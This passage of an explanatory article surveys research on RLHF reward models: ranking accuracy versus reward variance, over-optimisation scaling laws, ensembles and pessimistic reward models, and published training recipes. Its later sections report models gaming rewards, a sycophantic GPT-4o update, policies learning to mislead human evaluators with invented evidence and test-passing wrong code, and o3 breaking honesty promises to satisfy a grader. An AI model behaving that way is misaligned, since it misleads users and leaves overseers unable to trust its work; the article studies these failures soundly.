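| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
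| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

The policies improve in the same order as the reward models' accuracy, but there are only four reward models, and they come from different projects, so they differ in more than accuracy. Going from 70.2% to 72.0% accuracy coincided with 22 more wins per 100 comparisons, while going from 72.0% to 78.2% coincided with fewer losses but no more wins. On helpfulness requests, the automatic judge, Starling-34B, preferred the Pythia-trained policy, even though the Pythia reward model was 8 points less accurate there than Starling-7B. The judge is also from the same family as Starling-7B, which could have biased the other automatic comparisons towards the Starling-trained policy.

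These results conflict less with RewardBench 2 than the conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues included a reward model that was less accurate than guessing, and a comparison that includes such a poor model will show a benefit from accuracy. Malik and colleagues saw the same benefit at the low end of their range. The disagreement is about whether more accuracy still helps among decent reward models, and four such models are too few to settle it.

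Data quality also mattered without PPO. When the team used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, replacing the original HH-RLHF with the cleaned version raised its average Starling-34B score from −10.1 to −9.4. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the score rose from −9.3 to −9.0. The algorithm and its settings stayed the same, so the gains came from the data, at least by this measure.

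During PPO training, the average reward was highest with Beaver-7B, which produced the worst policy, and lowest with Starling-7B. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores from different models can't be compared. The scale and spacing of the scores also affect training, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure either.

### Right order, wrong spacing

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy tends to write.

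Suppose a policy writes A, B and C equally often, and C is the best. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have a ranking accuracy of 100%, and best-of-N would make the same choices with either. Now take the simplest possible policy, which has one adjustable number for each response and gives higher probabilities to responses with higher numbers. Without a KL penalty, a policy gradient update changes each number in proportion to

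probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

For C, this is 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, with the first reward model and about 0.0033 with the second. Training with the second reward model moves in the same direction but a hundred times more slowly.

With a KL penalty, even unlimited training would hardly change the second policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces C nearly all the time under the first reward model but only 37% of the time under the second.

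Razin and colleagues measure the separation with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. In the example, it is 0.67 for the first reward model and 0.000067 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3).

A variance 10,000 times smaller therefore multiplies this minimum by about 22. The actual delay can be longer, as in the example. The proof applies to language models that write one token at a time, but it assumes very small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

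Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. If a reward model distinguishes excellent essays from good ones but gives all poor essays nearly the same score, it is of little use for training a policy that writes only poor essays.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. In their construction, the inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above all others and ranks the rest badly, so the policy quickly learns to write that response. This extreme case shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast training, but most inaccurate reward models would do harm.

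### What normalising the scores changes

Normalisation puts the scores of different reward models on a common scale, which removes the difference in the example. Multiplying 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 by 100 gives 49, 50 and 51. These differ from 0, 1 and 2 only by a constant, which doesn't affect the update above.

Variance can remain low after normalisation, however, because a developer usually applies the same factor to all of a reward model's scores. Suppose the second reward model also gives strings of gibberish a score of −10. Its scores are then well spread across a broad collection of responses, and normalising them might change little. But the policy never writes gibberish, and the responses it writes are still only 0.01 apart. Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models before comparing them, so the differences they found aren't simply differences of scale.

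Some optimisers normalise scores within each prompt. GRPO, for example, would give A, B and C weights of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with either reward model, which restores the speed but also magnifies any errors in the closely spaced scores. Because the weights are the same either way, GRPO doesn't strengthen the reward relative to a separate KL penalty the way multiplying every score by 100 would. The harm from closely spaced scores therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Ivison and colleagues normalised PPO's advantages within each batch but left the rewards unchanged, and found their PPO runs robust to reward models with very different ranges.

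### Testing variance against accuracy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model and ArmoRM itself.

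| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But under the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy mattered more as training went on. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also generally reached a given true reward while staying closer to the starting policy.

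After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Averaging variance and accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the few reward models compared included one built to be perfectly accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

The results also show that ordinary benchmarks, which measure accuracy on a fixed dataset, can lead developers to pick the wrong reward model. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies.

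A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increases in its own score. But it was inaccurate, with a RewardBench score of 65.4 compared with 90.9 for the most accurate of the four, and the true reward didn't increase correspondingly. Widely spaced scores speed up training towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, so they help only if it ranks outputs mostly correctly.

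### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy also weights every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies mistakes by their effect on the true reward during policy gradient training. The analysis starts from the same update, in which a response gains probability mainly when the policy already writes it fairly often and its score is above the policy's average.

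Some reward model errors are benign. If the policy's average score for a prompt is 0.5 and a bad response gets 0.3 instead of 0, training still makes that response less likely. An error on a response the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because the update is multiplied by the response's probability. This second kind of error is safe only for a limited amount of training, because a response that is rare at the start may become common later.

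Harmful reward errors include giving a bad response the highest score, so that the policy learns to write it. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm if the policy writes it much more often than the best response. Training can then concentrate on the bad response first and take a long time to move away from it.

The **beneficial** errors are the most surprising. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time (true reward 1), a mediocre one 30% of the time (0.8) and a bad one 69% of the time (−1), so the average reward is −0.44. Multiplying each probability by the reward's distance from the average gives an upward push of 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first. Once it writes that response nearly all the time, the average is close to 0.8, the excellent response is only 0.2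 above it, and progress almost stops.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98 and training makes only the excellent response more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time when the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The benefit shrinks or disappears if the two good responses are similar, because learning one then makes the other more likely.

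The proofs assume a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. They are also about speed, since the simplified policy would eventually reach the same result with a correct reward in this example. In best-of-N, the same error could only hurt, because it would matter whenever no sample was excellent.

An experiment with a real language model suggests that mediocre responses can hinder training. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to obey two instructions at once, with a program checking each. When the policy started out much better at one instruction, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that obeyed both could lead it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both schemes usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where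 only partial credit worked.

### A harm-aware measure of accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust ranking accuracy. In their harm-aware accuracy, a wrong ranking doesn't count as a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 1.0, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.6. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, since training would push both responses down. If the rejected response scored 1.4, the ranking would be a mistake under both measures. Calculating the average requires some samples from the policy, which take little compute to generate compared with a training run.

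They tested the measure by training four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

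The predictions were still weak after this improvement, with correlations that stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, so developers choosing between reward models should at least test them on their own prompts. A short training run with each candidate takes more compute, but it also tests how the reward model, the policy and the optimiser work together.

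## What happens when the score is pushed too far

Optimising for a high score favours both good responses and ones that the reward model overrates. The further the optimisation goes, the more these errors affect the result. Past some point, the true reward stops rising and may fall, even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Comparing different optimisers and reward models helps to show whether the reward or PPO causes the problem.

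### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of labels, because people would have to judge the policy's responses at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, raised the proxy scores with best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

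With both optimisers the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these curves fit the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting policy scores zero. The constant a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how much the errors lower it as the policy moves away from its starting point. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

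In an example with invented constants, a is 0.8 for best-of-N and 0.5 for reinforcement learning, and b is 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 | out of reach | 0.90 |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.39 |

With best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 148 samples. A divergence of 9 takes about 22,000 samples, and the result is no better than choosing the best of 6. With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or 4.5, a divergence of about 20. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not see that the true score had peaked.

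Gao and colleagues think two kinds of error shape the curves. One is random noise in the scores. Choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky errors, so the true reward rises by less than the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of each gain that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the variance of the error is one-third the variance of quality, 75% of the gain in score is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't make the true reward fall. The true reward probably falls because some responses are unlike those in the reward model's training data, and shortcuts such as rewarding length can stop working for them.

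### What the optimisers had in common

Best-of-N has no value model, no clipping and no training, so its over-optimisation can't come from any of PPO's parts. DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes how the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4, change with distance. A quadratic in that distance fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that win rates rise and then fall. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

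PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-N did, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisers, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. PPO at first gained less gold score for the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak than best-of-N.

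So the optimiser affects when over-optimisation starts and how good the policy gets before then. PPO's limit on each update may also help a little. It slows the policy's drift from the starting point, and Gao and colleagues write that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They couldn't explain why, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

### What moved the peak

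Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while *b* shrank smoothly as the models grew. Small changes in *b* have large effects. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.07.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not help.

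The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The team tried only these two sizes, so the finding is tentative.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of n such draws is typically about s · √(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so nothing learned from them can identify a better response than the best of those. A policy at KL divergence K faces a separate limit of s ·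 √(2K). Together these give

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M))).

This version assumes that any response could answer any prompt. M is smaller in the full formula when only some could. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. The formula also suggests that the useful KL divergence grows with log M, so a developer with a hundred times as many comparisons could optimise further, to a KL divergence about 4.6 higher.

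To check this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained small Qwen3 reward models on them. With the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score that best-of-N reached, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The results hardly changed when the team replaced best-of-N with an approximation of the ideal policy under a KL penalty. However, they selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and they used no human labels.

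### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A gold model can't reveal mistakes in human judgement, because the experiment treats its scores as the truth. OpenAI met this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

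A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift worse.

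OpenAI's checks did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results.

In this case OpenAI changed the score, whereas in the gold-model experiments the optimiser pushed a fixed score past the point where it was a good guide. The new score may well have been a good guide to users' immediate approval. Stopping training earlier would have produced a milder version of the same behaviour, while weighting the parts of the score better could have prevented it. OpenAI didn't blame or name the reinforcement learning algorithm in its account, but this was its own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and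 newer data, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

Over-optimisation is harder to catch when the policy's mistakes also fool its human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this in two tasks, both using PPO. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to check each one.

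For the reading task, the team tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' errors before PPO | Evaluators' errors after PPO |
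|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time after PPO, up from 41.0%. The policies had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

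Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training, but other researchers later examined the published code and disputed that. During PPO, the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the policy usually didn't have the text it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded. When the critics repeated the training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

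The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. PPO now raised accuracy from below 50% to about 70%. When they cut the story short again, accuracy was much lower, though it didn't decline during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all of it. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained policies only for the reading task with the general reward model.

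The original team replied that many training programs cut long texts, and that hiding the story imitates a judge with no time to read it. Some real supervision does work this way, but this narrows the conclusion. The experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to persuade people when neither the reward model nor the policy has the information needed to answer correctly. It gives little evidence of how often this happens when they do. Both versions used PPO, so changing the information was enough to turn a failure into a success.

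### Making the reward model more cautious

Developers can try to make the reward model less likely to overrate unfamiliar responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying the last layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. The five tend to agree on familiar responses, so disagreement suggests that a response is unfamiliar and that its score may be too high.

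Suppose four of five reward models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 4, while all five give a second response 1.3. The first response has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.3, although only one model scores it above the second. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second response higher, 1.3 to 1. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first response scores 1.6 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.88, below the second response's 1.3, which doesn't change because its scores have no variance.

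The team tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. Simple averaging still led to over-optimisation. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. However, an ensemble can only catch errors that its members disagree on, so it would probably miss a bias towards flattery if all five reward models were trained on ratings that favour it.

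Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search for overrated responses and lower their scores. After ordinary training, their method repeatedly samples 64 responses to a prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce that response's lead over an ordinary one while still fitting the human labels, so a response keeps a high score only if the labels support it.

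They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, with PPO throughout. A larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

Without a penalty, PPO reached a terrible policy with the ordinary reward model and a good one with the pessimistic reward model. The good policy had moved very far from the reference model, so distance is harmful only when the scores become unreliable along the way. This is some of the most direct evidence that the reward causes the failure, because only the reward model changed.

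In the same table, the usual remedy of adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model achieved almost the same win rate as the pessimistic reward model, with much less effort. Pessimism had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

### Retraining as the policy changes

A reward model can also go out of date as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model partway through without collecting new responses or labels. They give each old preference pair a weight that reflects how likely the current policy would be to produce it:

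weight = [π(y_w) · π(y_l)] / [π_SFT(y_w) · π_SFT(y_l)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the preferred response, and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 3 × 2 = 6. Retraining the reward model with these weights puts more emphasis on the kinds of response the current policy has become more likely to write. The team also makes the current policy the new reference model, since the reward model should now be most accurate near it.

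In Reddit summarisation, two rounds of retraining raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.9% to 73.6%, and that of a Qwen2.5 policy from 80.5% to 89.6%, as judged by a gold model.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, new reference model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

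Changing only the reference model, which affects the KL penalty but not the reward, gave about two-thirds of the gain. The weights may have had little effect, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce their wide variation. This turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. Lowering the KL penalty's coefficient in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

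Fresh labels helped in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiments, and they should work better than reweighted ones because they can reveal errors that the old labels never covered. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by b · d · log k. With the invented constants, a single run to a KL divergence of 100 would end at 0.39, while four rounds covering the same distance would end at 3.17. This prediction assumes that every round starts with an equally good reward model and that distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

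### Stopping sooner

The usual remedies on the optimiser's side are a KL penalty and early stopping, and Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It also made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

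The proxy score doesn't show when actual quality peaks, so a developer has to use human evaluations or another reward model to decide when to stop. Stopping early also gives up improvements that a better reward model could have provided. But it takes almost no extra work and doesn't require guessing which errors the reward model makes.

A penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to small errors in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several actions are almost equally good, a tiny change in the reward can completely change the best policy. Suppose two responses score 1.00 and 1.01. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the second. If an error adds 0.02 to the first, the best policy always writes the first instead. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and a reference model that writes both equally often, the same error only lowers the second response's share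 from 52.5% to 47.5%. Xu proves a general version of this for a term that rewards randomness, and notes that the resulting policy chooses the best action less consistently.

### What training teaches about the grader

All of these remedies assume that the policy drifts towards high scores. A capable model might also learn to work out what earns high scores from a reward model or any other automated grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

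*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for something close to this. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

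The team separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change their beliefs. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then follows its supposed grader, the model is reward-seeking. The team used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test.

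They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

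The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by test. Their choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader.

The best evidence against blaming every failure on the reward is that two policies can earn identical rewards throughout training, one by doing what its developers want and the other by doing what it predicts the grader will reward. Scoring their responses more accurately wouldn't distinguish them, so which one results depends partly on the training process.

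However, the study doesn't show that PPO is responsible, because it compared stages of one training run rather than different algorithms. That run also aimed at general capabilities, not specifically at human preferences. Flawed rewards may also strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

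## How working pipelines divide the effort

The recipes that companies publish for their models show where teams that needed results spent their time and money. They are weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments, because companies with a model to release change many parts of RLHF at once rather than one at a time.

### Llama 2: a million comparisons and two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta put most of its annotation effort into comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that the team stopped collecting written example answers at 27,540, after finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written example.

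Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, so the newest ones covered the kinds of responses the latest model tended to write. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without these new comparisons.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, as when a user asks how to make a bomb. During PPO, the reward was based on the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. The priority on safety was therefore part of the reward and would have applied with any optimiser.

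The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons correctly, and the safety model predicted 64.5% of new safety comparisons correctly. Many of these pairs were close in quality. When annotators had rated one response significantly better, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. Touvron and colleagues write that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Later PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues don't support this for reward models that are already decent.

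Meta produced five versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with the largest model generating the samples for all sizes. After that, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling result. The third version, trained without PPO, already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when scored by Meta's own reward models. Those reward models may favour a policy trained on them, and the lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. Still, it seems that repeated rounds of collecting comparisons and selecting the best samples produced much of the improvement.

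With rejection sampling, the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on samples from the second. The team fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions, which changed the data but not the algorithm.

PPO took up little of the schedule. A run on the 70-billion-parameter model lasted 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, while the project took several months.

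### From PPO to DPO

Meta left PPO out of the final recipe for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model and a language model as the "backbone" of training after pretraining. This training ran in six rounds. In each round, the current model typically wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta then fine-tuned a model on these and other examples, and finished the round by training it with DPO on the most recent human comparisons.

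Meta now used the reward model mainly to choose training examples, and also used its scores to clean the dataset. It kept an example if the reward model's score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 itself gave the example full marks. The two methods often gave different results, and combining them found more good examples than either alone.

Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores for this comparison, so it's hard to know how well Meta tuned PPO.

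The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, gave more detail about its own choice in *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The ratings became about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The team compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of the model. These included SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length.

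| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

These results partly conflict with the claim that the reward side matters most. Length-normalised DPO was both the best and the worst method, depending on its settings, and cutting training from three passes over the data to one raised its score by 3.9 points. By contrast, replacing GPT-4o with any of four other AI judges changed the average by at most 0.7 points. All five judges were strong models, though, so the test covered a narrow range of label quality. The method tested with the most settings also had the most chances of getting a high score.

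In a later comparison using the same prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work might improve PPO's result. It chose DPO as the more economical option.

### When a program checks the answer

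*Tulu 3* still used PPO in its last stage, with a different kind of reward. For about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following, a program checked each response and gave it 10 points if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The team also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the program's correctness check on school mathematics problems. The check worked better alone, and the added scores made the results noisier. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent language model, gives a similar reason for using only checkable tasks. The model's developers wanted to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

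Meta had already found automated checks useful without reinforcement learning. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on code the model had written didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code and its tests, asked the model to fix the failures, and kept only the dialogues whose code passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

Tülu 3 still used a learned reward model. PPO's value model worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model, even though that model no longer supplied the reward.

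The gains were modest for the compute involved. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for DPO. It raised the score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Weakening the KL penalty usually lowered the average, so even a correct reward can do harm if it covers only a few skills.

Program checks also change what people have to provide. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a checkable task still needs an accompanying answer or set of tests. A reward model, by contrast, is trained on past human judgements and can then score new tasks.

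This shift supports the view that the reward matters more than PPO, because in the school mathematics test PPO stayed the same and the result changed with the reward. But the shift is evidence against the learned reward model in particular, since removing that model improved the result.

### Rubrics and AI judges

A program can't check whether a story is moving or an explanation is clear, so developers still need some form of judgement for open-ended requests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models apply to almost anything but can be opaque, while program checks are reliable but only work when the outcome can be checked. The paper cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large training runs combine several kinds of reward.

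One common compromise is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. If a user has mentioned a shellfish allergy, one criterion might be that the suggested dishes contain no shellfish. A program checks the criteria it can, and a language model judges the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines the results into one number, which GRPO uses like any other reward. If a program can check every criterion, the method is the same as training with verifiable rewards.

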